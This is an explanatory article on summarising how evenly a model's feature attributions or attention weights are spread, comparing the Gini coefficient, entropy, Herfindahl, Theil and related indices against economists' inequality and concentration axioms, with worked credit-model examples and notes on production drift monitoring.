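# Choosing a summary measure of how a model distributes its reliance

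## What is being summarised when a model's reliance is reduced to one number?

A machine-learning model produces an output from many pieces of information. A credit model produces a score from an applicant's income, debts and employment history, and a language model produces the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. Some of these inputs affect the output a great deal and others hardly at all. Researchers have developed methods that give each input a number for its contribution to the output, so each output has a list of numbers, with one for each table column, token or image region.

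Reading thousands of such lists is impractical, so engineers and researchers often reduce each one to a single number that records how evenly the scores are spread across the pieces. Most of these measures come from other fields. Economists use the Gini coefficient, which Corrado Gini published in 1912, to measure income inequality within a country, and the Herfindahl index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Shannon entropy comes from the mathematical theory of communication. All three can be calculated for any list of non-negative amounts, including scores from a neural network. They do not always agree, and choosing among them requires knowing what the list contains.

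### Attributions

An attribution is a score for how much one input feature, token or internal component contributed to a model's output, according to a stated method. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen attribution methods on models that process documents, and grouped the methods by whether they rely on backpropagation, perturbation or attention.

Backpropagation methods start from the output and work backwards through the network to obtain the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. The simplest useful version multiplies each input's gradient by the input's value. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that this is the same as a single step of a better-known method, Integrated Gradients. That method needs a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line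 from x′ to the real input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled. Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana (2025), in *TriGuard*, a set of safety tests for image classifiers, give the formula for a model f as:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂x_i da

In practice software replaces the integral with an average over a fixed number of points. Saifullah and colleagues used 200.

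Perturbation methods alter the input and record what happens to the output. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its reference value, and occlusion slides a window along the input and replaces whatever lies under it. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is more thorough. It takes every subset S of the other features, measures how much adding feature i to that subset changes the output v, and averages the results. In the form that Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use, for n features:

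φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, size of S)

Here C counts the subsets of a given size. There are only 16 subsets of the other four features when a model has five, but 2⁴⁹⁹ subsets of the other tokens when the input has 500, so practical methods use a sample of the subsets.

On a simple enough model, the choice of attribution method makes no difference. Suppose a credit model adds up weighted features, each extra $10,000 of income adds 0.5 to the score, and an applicant earns $20,000 more than the reference applicant. Integrated Gradients, ablation and the Shapley value all give income an attribution of 1.0. On real networks, the methods give different attributions, which changes the summary number. On the same models and documents, Saifullah and colleagues found that occlusion and feature ablation ranked among the best methods on measures of how concise the attributions are,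 while KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, ranked near the bottom. An engineer who changes the attribution method therefore can't fairly compare the new summary numbers with the old ones.

### Attention weights

Most current language models are transformers, networks that contain many components called attention heads. At each step, a head compares a vector for the current token (the query) with a vector for each available token (the keys) to get one raw relevance score per token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head draws information from the tokens in these proportions.

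A model already computes attention weights when producing its answer, so using them takes little extra compute. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, report that summarising them adds under 1% to the compute needed to run the model, whereas Integrated Gradients with 200 steps needs 200 gradient calculations. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads yields 1,024 separate lists of weights for every token it produces.

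Reliance is how much the model's output would change if someone changed an input, and researchers measure it by intervening. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) checks attribution scores by setting an internal feature to zero and recording what the language model then does. Attributions and attention weights are only estimates or proxies of reliance, and they can be badly wrong. In the number-theory network of *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), the input with the largest measured effect received less than 1% of one head's attention.

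### From scores to shares

Attention weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they are already shares. Attribution scores have to be converted, because a score can be negative when a feature pushes the output down. Bhatt and colleagues divide each score's absolute value by the sum of all the absolute values, and most later work does the same.

In the credit example, the model has five features. Income contributes +1.0 to an applicant's score, existing debt −0.4, years in the current job +0.3, age of the oldest account +0.2 and recent credit applications −0.1. The signed contributions add up to 1.0, which is how far this applicant's score is above the reference applicant's. The magnitudes add up to 2.0, and dividing each magnitude by that total gives shares of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

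The shares no longer show that debt counted against the applicant, or how large the scores were overall. An applicant whose five attributions were all ten times larger would have the same shares. The shares also depend on what the analyst counts as one unit and on the order of operations. Saifullah and colleagues add up signed scores within each word before computing any summary, so two halves of a word with scores of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel. An analyst who took magnitudes first would give the same word 0.6. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) computes the shares from a greyscale picture of the attribution map, with 256 possible levels of brightness per pixel. "The entropy of the attributions" can therefore mean different quantities in different papers, even when the formula is the same.

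### What a monitor does with the number

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and described a common monitoring process. Engineers define the expected behaviour, a baseline and an acceptable range. Software then compares data from the running system with the baseline and alerts someone when a reading falls outside the range. Engineers track changes in attribution this way, along with other properties. They do so partly because the correct answers are often missing after deployment, which prevents them from measuring accuracy directly. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a doctoral thesis, investigates whether shifts in attributions can reveal a loss of performance in that situation.

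Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes a commercial service that checks each feature's attributions every 24 hours by default and logs an alert when their distance from the baseline passes a threshold. The reasoning is that the relative importance of features stays roughly constant in a stable system. *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a service that reduces the change across all features to one number. In its example of a college admissions model, the attributions in the training data are 0.70 for SAT score, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank, while in live use they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. A formula from search-engine evaluation compares the two rankings and gives 1 when they match. Here it gives 0.69, which triggers an alert because it is below 0.90. Amazon closed the service to new customers on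 30 July 2026.

An alarm rule can be more elaborate than a single threshold. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor that scores the quality of search and recommendation results. It doesn't score attributions, but its rule would work equally well on a daily Gini coefficient. Every four hours, the monitor compares the latest mean score with a seven-day baseline. A drop of 1.5 points triggers a warning, and a drop of 2.5 triggers a critical alert. A sudden rise of 2.0 also triggers an alert, because a jump in a stable system is more likely to be a data fault than a real improvement. The monitor also compares the last seven days with the last thirty to catch slow decline.

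A monitor can also score individual inputs, and hold back or escalate answers with suspicious scores. The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four right answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. A detector with an AUROC well below 0.5 is also useful, because reversing the sign of its scores turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8.

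The AUROC depends only on the ordering of the scores, so an engineer cannot work out from it where to set the threshold or how many false alarms to expect. If ten answers in 10,000 are wrong, a detector that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones will flag eight wrong answers and 999 right ones. Naveed and colleagues found that evidence from live use is scarce. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live production.

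### The Lorenz curve and the common indices

In 1905, the American economist Max Lorenz proposed a way to draw a distribution. For the credit applicant, we sort the five features from the smallest share to the largest and add up their shares one at a time. The first fifth of the features holds 0.05 of the total, the first two-fifths hold 0.15, three-fifths hold 0.30, four-fifths hold 0.50, and all five hold 1. The Lorenz curve plots these totals against the fraction of features counted and joins the points. If every feature had the same share, the curve would be a straight diagonal. Here it sags below the diagonal and climbs steeply at the end, where income is added.

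The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. The area under the diagonal is 0.50 and the area under this curve is 0.30, so the coefficient is 0.40. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) gives a formula that doesn't require drawing the curve. The formula is in the table below, where s_(k) is the k-th smallest share. With n units the coefficient cannot exceed 1 − 1/n, which is 0.80 for five features.

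Shannon entropy is the average of −log s_i (natural log), with each unit weighted by its own share. Unlike the Gini coefficient, it falls as the list becomes more concentrated. Bhatt and colleagues call the entropy of attribution shares the "complexity" of an explanation, and they prefer lower complexity because people find explanations with few features easier to understand.

The largest possible entropy is log n, so longer lists can reach higher values. Many researchers divide by log n to get a figure between 0 and 1. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) reviews work on attention heads that does this. The division can almost remove the difference between two results. Mahato and colleagues report attribution entropies of 6.06 for a small network on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, and 7.40 for the same design on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The images have 784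 and 3,072 pixel values respectively. If each value counts as one unit, the normalised figures are 0.91 and 0.92.

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares, 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.325. Squaring gives more weight to large shares, so income alone supplies more than three-quarters of the total. The reciprocal, 3.08, is the effective number of features, meaning that this list is as concentrated as one with about three equal features. The top-one share is the largest share. The Theil index is the average logarithm of the ratio of each feature's share to an equal share, with each feature weighted by its share.

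| Index | Formula | Example | Five equal shares | One feature holds everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 1 − 2 Σ s_(k) (n − k + ½)/n | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Shannon entropy, H | −Σ s_i log s_i | 1.333 | 1.609 | 0 |
| Normalised entropy | H / log n | 0.828 | 1 | 0 |
| Theil index | Σ s_i log(n s_i) | 0.276 | 0 | 1.609 |
| Herfindahl index | Σ s_i² | 0.325 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Effective number | 1 / Σ s_i² | 3.08 | 5 | 1 |
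| Top-one share | largest s_i | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |

This applicant's attributions have a normalised entropy of 83% of the maximum, which on its own would suggest that they are fairly even. Their Gini coefficient is half the maximum possible with five features. Both figures are correct, but an alarm threshold set for one measure cannot be used for the other.

None of the seven indices depends on which feature holds which share. In the admissions example from AWS, the ranking of the features reversed completely, but the effective number fell only from 2.10 to 1.85. If the SAT score and class rank had simply swapped attributions, every index in the table would have stayed the same.

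### Three families with a parameter

Economists have also built families of indices in which a parameter sets how much the large and small units count. The generalized entropy family is:

GE(α) = Σ [(n s_i)^α − 1] / [n α(α − 1)]

A larger α gives more weight to the largest shares. The formula is undefined at α = 0 and α = 1, so its limits are used there. The limit at 0 is the mean log deviation, −(1/n) Σ log(n s_i), and the limit at 1 is the Theil index. At α = 2, the formula equals (n × Herfindahl − 1)/2. In the credit example, the values are 0.290, 0.276 and 0.313 for α = 0, 1 and 2.

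The Atkinson family, after the British economist Anthony Atkinson, is:

A(ε) = 1 − [(1/n) Σ (n s_i)^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε))

The parameter ε is zero or more, and a larger value gives more weight to the smallest shares. At ε = 1, the bracketed average becomes a geometric mean. The example gives 0.134 at ε = 0.5, 0.252 at ε = 1 and 0.427 at ε = 2.

Leslie Hannah and John Kay devised the third family for market shares. In its effective-number form it is:

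HK(α) = [Σ s_i^α]^(1/(1 − α))

As α rises, units with small shares count for less. When α is near zero, the formula gives approximately the number of units with a non-zero share, which is 5 in the example. At α = 1, the limit is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, 3.79. At α = 2, the result is the effective number from the table, 3.08. For very large α, it approaches 2, which is 1 divided by the top-one share.

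### One index under several names

The Theil index and Shannon entropy are close relatives. Because the shares sum to 1, the logarithm in the Theil formula splits into two parts:

Σ s_i log(n s_i) = log n + Σ s_i log s_i = log n − H

In the example, 1.609 − 1.333 = 0.276. The Theil index is also the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the shares from equal weights of 1/n, Σ s_i log(s_i ÷ 1/n). This divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Swapping the two distributions gives a different measure, the mean log deviation, which is infinite if any share is zero.

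Machine-learning researchers have arrived at these quantities from different starting points. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) uses the divergence of each head's attention from uniform weights to detect false answers. This divergence simplifies to the logarithm of the number of tokens minus the entropy, which is the Theil index of the attention weights. Ostmeier and colleagues start from how easily further training would move a head's attention, and derive a quantity equal to one minus the sum of the squared weights, or one minus the Herfindahl index. Their "2-Rényi entropy" is the logarithm of the effective number. Hurley and Rickard's comparison includes a measure from signal processing, a ratio of two vector norms, whose square is the Herfindahl index.

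These identities reduce the number of distinct choices. When a monitor scores one list per input and all the lists have the same length, entropy, normalised entropy and the Theil index put the inputs in the same order or its exact reverse, so their AUROCs are identical once their signs are aligned. The Herfindahl index and the effective number match each other in the same way, so the seven rows of the table give only four different orderings. When the lists differ in length, log n varies between inputs, so entropy, normalised entropy and the Theil index can order the same inputs in three different ways.

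## Which properties do economists ask of such an index?

Even with lists of equal length, an engineer has four orderings to choose from. Economists who study incomes faced the same choice a century ago. They wrote down requirements, called axioms, for how an index should respond to simple changes in a list, such as moving money from one person to another, and rejected indices that didn't meet them. Economists who study markets later wrote their own axioms, some of which contradict the ones for incomes.

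In the formulas below, x is a list of magnitudes x_1, …, x_n, and I is an index that rises as the list becomes more uneven. Entropy falls instead, so its sign needs reversing before it is compared with such an index.

### The axioms for incomes

Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which unit holds which amount:

I(x_1, x_2, …, x_n) = I(x_2, x_1, …, x_n)

Every index discussed here has this property, as the example of the college admissions model showed.

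The transfer principle is more demanding. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, proposed it with a reference to an earlier book by the economist Arthur Pigou. Moving income from a richer person to a poorer one must lower inequality, as long as the transfer does not more than reverse their positions. Equivalently, moving an amount d from a smaller unit to a larger one must raise the index:

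I(…, x_i − d, …, x_j + d, …) > I(x), where x_i ≤ x_j and 0 < d ≤ x_i

In the credit example, suppose 0.05 moves from the oldest account, which has a share of 0.10, to years in the job, which has 0.15. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.42, the Herfindahl index from 0.325 to 0.335 and the Theil index from 0.276 to 0.319. The top-one share stays at 0.50, so it fails the requirement that an index rise when share moves from a smaller holder to a larger one.

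Dalton used the principle to reject the mean deviation, the average distance from the mean, because it doesn't change when money is transferred among people who are all above the mean or all below it. A government could tax people just above the mean to pay for "additional comforts for millionaires" without changing the mean deviation. In the credit example, it is 0.12 both before and after the transfer.

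Scale invariance means that multiplying every magnitude by the same positive number λ changes nothing:

I(λx) = I(x)

The variance fails this test, because multiplying all five of the applicant's magnitudes by ten raises it from 0.10 to 10. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, passes.

Dalton did not accept scale invariance. He defined inequality as the welfare a population would have if its income were shared equally, divided by the welfare it actually has. If a person's welfare is the logarithm of their income, two people with incomes of 10 and 1,000 have an inequality of 1.35. Multiplying both incomes by ten lowers it to 1.23, and Dalton concluded that proportional growth reduces inequality. None of the seven common measures he tested behaved this way, and later economists adopted scale invariance instead. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, notes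 that scale invariance is attractive when incomes are multiplied only because the currency changes. It is less attractive when a society becomes richer, because people might judge the same income shares differently in a poor country and a prosperous one.

Replication invariance means that copying the whole list changes nothing:

I(x, x) = I(x)

If we copy the applicant's five features to make ten, the Gini coefficient stays at 0.40 and the Theil index at 0.276. The Herfindahl index halves to 0.1625, and entropy rises from 1.33 to 2.03. Dalton accepted the axiom that copying a population should leave an inequality index unchanged, because copying multiplies the population's possible and actual welfare by the same factor and so preserves their ratio.

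Dalton also held that giving everyone the same extra amount reduces inequality. As one of his footnotes implies, this follows from two of the other axioms, scale invariance and the transfer principle. For example, adding 0.5 to each number in the list 1, 3, 5 gives 1.5, 3.5, 5.5. We can reach the same list in two steps. First, we raise all three numbers in proportion, to 1.17, 3.50 and 5.83, which leaves a scale-invariant index unchanged. Then we move 0.33 from the largest number to the smallest, which must lower the index under the transfer principle.

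### Agreement with the Lorenz curve

If one list's Lorenz curve lies below another's in some places and never above it, the first list is more uneven. An index agrees with the Lorenz ordering if it is always higher for the more uneven list. Any index that satisfies the four axioms agrees with this ordering because, when two lists have the same length and total, a series of transfers from smaller to larger units turns the upper curve into the lower one. Scale and replication invariance extend the result to lists with different totals and lengths.

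Serge-Christophe Kolm in 1969 and Anthony Atkinson in 1970 showed that ranking distributions by their Lorenz curves can correspond to ranking them by social welfare when total income is fixed (Foster, Majumdar and Mitra, 1990, *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*). More precisely, according to Cowell, if two distributions have the same mean, the one with the higher Lorenz curve has higher welfare under every welfare function that satisfies the transfer principle. In a tribute after Atkinson's death, seventeen economists credited his 1970 paper with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality (Aaberge, 2017).

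US household incomes illustrate the agreement. The Lorenz curve for 2004 lies below the curve for 1974, and all seven indices that Cowell calculated rose between those years. The Gini coefficient rose by 18%, from 0.395 to 0.466, and the Theil index by 52%, from 0.267 to 0.406. The axioms determine the direction of the change but not its size, so an engineer cannot use them to set an alarm threshold.

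They don't settle the direction either when the curves cross. Compare the credit applicant with a second applicant whose shares are 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10:

| Index | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Theil index | 0.276 | 0.382 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 2 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

The second applicant has a larger top share, which raises the Theil index, but the first has a smaller bottom share, which this Atkinson index is more sensitive to. All three indices satisfy the axioms, but each gives a different ranking of the two applicants.

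Economists also want the transfer principle for welfare reasons, since an extra dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. This reasoning doesn't carry over to attributions, because nobody becomes better off when a score depends less on income and more on debt. An engineer can still use the principle to define "more concentrated", but needs other evidence to judge whether concentration is good or bad.

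### Why markets need different axioms

Economists who study competition want to know how much power the sellers in a market have. They usually expect fewer sellers, or a more dominant leading seller, to mean higher prices and less choice, so their indices have to reflect both the number of sellers and how unequal they are in size.

Inequality and concentration indices differ most clearly in how they treat replication. If two identical countries unite, each person keeps the same place in the income distribution, so we can reasonably say that inequality hasn't changed. But customers have twice as many sellers to choose from after two identical markets unite. Marshall Hall and Nicolaus Tideman, who published a list of desirable properties for concentration indices in 1967, therefore required that splitting every firm into k equal parts should divide the index by k. The Herfindahl index meets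 this requirement. Like the income economists, Hall and Tideman wanted the index to rise when a firm gains share from a smaller one.

Leslie Hannah and John Kay published seven criteria in 1977. The first uses a concentration curve, which ranks firms from largest to smallest and plots their cumulative share against the number of firms counted, whereas the Lorenz curve uses the fraction. Latreille and Mackley, in *Using Excel to Illustrate Hannah and Kay's Concentration Axioms*, provide a small classroom case for each criterion. Calculating two indices for these cases gives the following results:

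| Hannah and Kay's criterion | Case | Herfindahl | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A market with a higher concentration curve has a higher index | Four firms with 40, 30, 25 and 5%, against eleven firms led by 38 and 28% | 0.315 against 0.253: passes | 0.275 against 0.638: fails |
| Sales moving from a smaller to a larger firm raise the index | The smallest of five firms loses half its sales to the next smallest | 0.285 to 0.289: passes | 0.36 to 0.37: passes |
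| Entry by a firm of below-average size lowers the index | A fifth firm takes 5% of each rival's sales | 0.315 to 0.287: passes | 0.275 to 0.360: fails |
| A merger raises the index | The fifth and sixth of eleven firms merge | 0.253 to 0.254: passes | 0.638 to 0.614: fails |
| Random switching by customers lowers the index | 30% of each firm's customers switch | 0.315 to 0.273: passes | 0.275 to 0.165: passes |
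| A smaller entrant has less effect than a larger one | The new firm takes 5% or 10% of each rival's sales | Falls by 0.028 or 0.050: passes | Rises by 0.085 or 0.045: fails |
| Random growth raises the index | Of eight equal firms, four double and four halve | 0.125 to 0.170: passes | 0 to 0.30: passes |

The Gini coefficient fails on entry and mergers, as any inequality index must. Suppose three firms have 50%, 25% and 25% of a market and the two smaller ones merge. The two remaining firms are equal, so any inequality index must fall to its minimum, although the market has lost a competitor. When a small firm enters a market of equal firms, firm sizes become less even, so the index must rise.

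du Pisanie (2013), in *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm*, tested the common indices on eleven invented markets and found the same division. In one case, the two smallest of five firms merge, and the market shares change from 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5% to 35, 30, 20 and 15%. The Herfindahl index rises from 0.265 to 0.275, while the Gini coefficient falls from 0.320 to 0.175. Normalised entropy goes from 0.889 to 0.963, which also indicates a more even market. A monopoly has a Gini coefficient of zero, because a single firm has nobody to be unequal to, although du Pisanie notes that some textbooks give monopoly as the case where the coefficient is highest.

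The choice of index has changed the conclusions of studies. Du Pisanie reports that Fourie and Smit used the Gini coefficient in 1989 and found that concentration in South African manufacturing tended to rise from 1972 to 1982. In 1992, Leach reworked the figures for 1972 to 1985 with two concentration indices. The number of firms needed to reach 80% of sales showed no upward trend, and the Hall-Tideman index, also known as the Rosenbluth index, fell.

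The Hall-Tideman index equals 1/[n(1 − G)], where G is the Gini coefficient. Including n turns an inequality index into a concentration index. Hannah and Kay listed the Hall-Tideman index as unsatisfactory and said it failed their entry and merger criteria. Du Pisanie found no such failure in the test cases, and it can be shown algebraically that a merger always raises the index and a below-average entrant always lowers it.

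Features and tokens can resemble either the firms in a concentration index or the people in an inequality index. An engineer who wants to know whether a model relies on only two or three inputs needs a concentration index. An inequality index suits comparisons of how evenly two models spread their reliance, whatever the number of inputs.

### Six criteria for sparse signals

Signal-processing researchers face a similar problem. They call a signal sparse if a few of its coefficients hold most of its energy, and they have invented many ways to measure this. Hurley and Rickard translated the income axioms into six criteria and used them to compare fifteen measures. Four of the criteria come from Dalton, with scale invariance replacing his own view on proportional growth:

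- "Robin Hood" is the transfer principle.
- "Scaling" is scale invariance.
- "Rising tide" means that adding the same amount to every coefficient lowers the index, unless all the coefficients are equal.
- "Cloning" is replication invariance.
- "Bill Gates" means that once one coefficient is large enough, making it larger still raises the index.
- "Babies" means that adding a coefficient of zero raises the index.

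Their two theorems show that the criteria overlap. The first is that any index satisfying Robin Hood and scaling also satisfies Bill Gates. For example, moving a fifth of each smaller number in the list 1, 2, 5 to the largest gives 0.8, 1.6, 5.6. Under Robin Hood, this transfer raises the index. Dividing everything by 0.8 then gives 1, 2, 7, which under scaling leaves the index unchanged. The list 1, 2, 7 must therefore have a higher index than 1, 2, 5.

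The other theorem is that Robin Hood, scaling and cloning together imply babies. By cloning, three copies of the list 1, 3 have the same index as the list itself. Taking everything from one copy and dividing it between the other two gives 1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 0 and 0, and by Robin Hood this raises the index. Multiplying by two-thirds leaves the index unchanged and gives 1, 3, 1, 3, 0 and 0, which is two copies of 1, 3, 0. Adding a zero to the original list therefore raises the index, so no index can satisfy these three criteria and also ignore added zeros.

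In Hurley and Rickard's scorecard, only the Gini coefficient passes all six tests. The Hoyer measure comes second with five. It equals (√n − √m)/(√n − 1), where m is the effective number. It fails only cloning, because it falls from 0.39 to 0.32 when we copy the credit applicant's features. Hurley and Rickard accept that cloning is arguable for some applications, and note that the two measures are equally good by their criteria when the number of coefficients is fixed. The number of zeros, the traditional measure of sparsity, passes two tests. It fails Robin Hood because 0, 1, 3, 5 and 0, 2, 3, 4 contain the same number of zeros.

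The scorecard has an error that affects the Herfindahl index. Hurley and Rickard mark its square root, one of their fifteen measures, as failing rising tide. On their test lists, it falls from 0.657 for 1, 3, 5 to 0.637 for 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, as rising tide requires. They also prove that it passes Robin Hood and state that it passes scaling, and Dalton's argument shows that any index with those two properties must pass rising tide. Its correct score is four out of six.

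Two versions of Shannon entropy fail all six tests, but neither is the entropy of the shares, so these failures don't show that entropy is a poor summary of attributions. One version uses the raw magnitudes without dividing by their total. The other squares the magnitudes before converting them to shares, which can reverse the direction in which entropy changes. For example, changing the list from 1, 1, 10 to 0, 2, 10 moves one unit between the two small coefficients and makes the list more concentrated. The entropy of the ordinary shares falls from 0.57 to 0.45, as it should, but the entropy of the squared version rises from 0.11 to 0.16.

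### The Gini coefficient is not the only index that passes

The Theil index also satisfies all six criteria, though Hurley and Rickard did not test it. Lasso de la Vega, Urrutia and Volij (2009), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Theil inequality ordering*, list the transfer principle, scale invariance and replication invariance among its properties. By Hurley and Rickard's theorems, it must then also satisfy the Bill Gates and babies criteria. It satisfies rising tide because adding a positive constant to every number moves the Lorenz curve towards the diagonal. For the list 1, 3, 5, adding 0.5 to each number lowers the Theil index from 0.162 to 0.116.

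The same reasoning applies to any index that satisfies the first three axioms, because the other criteria follow from them. Cowell notes that the coefficient of variation, like the Gini coefficient, satisfies these axioms. So does every member of the generalized entropy family with α above zero, so infinitely many indices meet all the criteria. The Gini coefficient was the only one of them among the fifteen indices Hurley and Rickard considered.

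Further axioms can narrow the choice, though not necessarily to the Gini coefficient. Lasso de la Vega and colleagues add continuity and two conditions on how inequality in part of a population affects inequality in the whole, and prove that only the ordering given by the Theil index satisfies the full set. Whether an engineer should want those extra conditions depends on whether the monitor's reading has to be split between groups of features.

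Researchers who study attributions nevertheless adopted the Gini coefficient. In 2018, Prasad Chalasani and colleagues used it in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* to measure the sparseness of attributions. They found that networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs had sparser attributions than ordinary networks. Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations that Anna Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2022, offers the same measure under the name "sparseness", alongside the entropy measure of Bhatt and colleagues.

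As Hurley and Rickard define it, the Gini coefficient runs from 0 when all scores are equal to 1 − 1/n when only one of the n scores is non-zero. People often give the maximum as 1, and Hurley and Rickard themselves list a range of 0 to 1 as one of the measure's advantages. The difference hardly matters for the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image, where the maximum is 0.999, but it does matter for a credit model with a handful of features.

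Dividing the coefficient by 1 − 1/n fixes its maximum at 1 but breaks replication invariance. The credit applicant's adjusted coefficient is 0.50, and it falls to 0.44 when we copy the five features. No index that satisfies the transfer principle, scale invariance and replication invariance can have a maximum of 1 for every number of features. Such an index must rise when we add a zero, so it must be higher for 0, 0, 1 than for 0, 1 and can't equal 1 for both.

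The table below compares the main indices on the income and market criteria, with the signs of entropy, normalised entropy and the effective number reversed. It excludes the extreme cases in which all shares are equal or one unit holds everything. No index can meet every criterion, because one that ignores copying and satisfies the transfer principle must rate any market of equal firms as the least concentrated possible, whether it has two firms or two hundred.

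| Index | Transfer principle | Scale invariance | Replication invariance | Equal additions lower it | Added zeros raise it | Small entrants lower it | Mergers raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Theil index | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Coefficient of variation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hoyer measure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
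| Normalised entropy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shannon entropy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Herfindahl index | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effective number | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hall-Tideman index | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Top-one share | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

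## Should the summary ignore the overall size of the attributions?

All ten indices in the table above are scale-invariant, so none of them changes if you divide every attribution by 1,000. This is useful when the overall size reflects only the units of measurement, but it is a drawback when the size shows whether the model relied on its inputs at all.

### What scale invariance makes comparable

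Suppose the lender in the credit example starts multiplying the model's output by 50 to express it in points. This change would set off an alarm on the raw total of the attributions, even though the ranking of applicants and every index in the table would stay the same.

A formula that Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, derive for Integrated Gradients shows exactly what drops out. It covers a network with one layer, which applies some function to a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights w:

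IG_i = [f(x) − f(x′)] × w_i(x_i − x′_i) / Σ_j w_j(x_j − x′_j)

The first factor is the distance between the model's output and its output for the reference input. It is the same for every feature, so it cancels when we compute shares.

For example, suppose the credit score is the log-odds of repayment, and a second version of the model reports the probability. If the reference applicant has log-odds of 0 and our applicant has log-odds of 1, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and income's attribution is 0.23. If their log-odds are 4 and 5, the probability rises only from 0.982 to 0.993, and income's attribution is 0.011. The shares are the same in both cases, although one set of attributions is about twenty times larger. In deeper networks, changing the output units can also change the shares.

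Scale invariance also removes the difference in units between attribution methods, but not their disagreements about which inputs matter.

### Attention weights and value vectors

Attention weights already sum to 1, so whether the summary ignores overall size matters for them only when an analyst multiplies each weight by the length of the token's value vector. A head's output is the weighted sum of these vectors. If a head has weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the value vectors have lengths of 0.01, 1 and 1, the products are about 0.007, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token then has 67% of the attention but only 2% of the weighted total. If all three vectors had a length of 0.01, the shares would equal the attention weights, but the head would add almost nothing to the model's computation.

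*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens. The researchers scored the heads of 14 language models in twelve ways, set the outputs of the lowest-ranked heads to zero, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They could remove 4.6% of heads on average while keeping accuracy within about one percentage point of the original when they chose heads by how much attention went to the first token, and 12.2% when they used the best of the other eleven scores for each model. Picking the best of eleven after the fact inflates the second figure, but a single score, the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, ranked first for eight of the models and in the top three for 13.

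One of the twelve scores, the average entropy of a head's attention, is a relative index, and it wasn't the best score for any of the 14 models. An engineer who logs the entropy of attention weights should therefore also log the length of the head's output, since the weights alone don't show whether the head is doing anything.

### When every score is small

The attributions (8, 1, 1) and (0.008, 0.001, 0.001) both have a Herfindahl index of 0.66 and a Gini coefficient of 0.47. Counting the scores of at least 0.1 instead gives three for the first list and zero for the second.

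The second list may be only noise. If the model ignores all three features and a sampling-based attribution method returns errors of up to 0.001, one run might give (0.0008, 0.0001, 0.0001) and the next (0.0003, 0.0004, 0.0003). Their Herfindahl indices, 0.66 and 0.34, would both look normal on a dashboard.

Noise that adds a constant to every score causes a different error. Adding 1 to each score in (8, 1, 1) gives (9, 2, 2), and the Herfindahl index falls from 0.66 to 0.53. The "rising tide" criterion requires this fall, and the new scores are proportionally more even, but the model's reliance hasn't changed.

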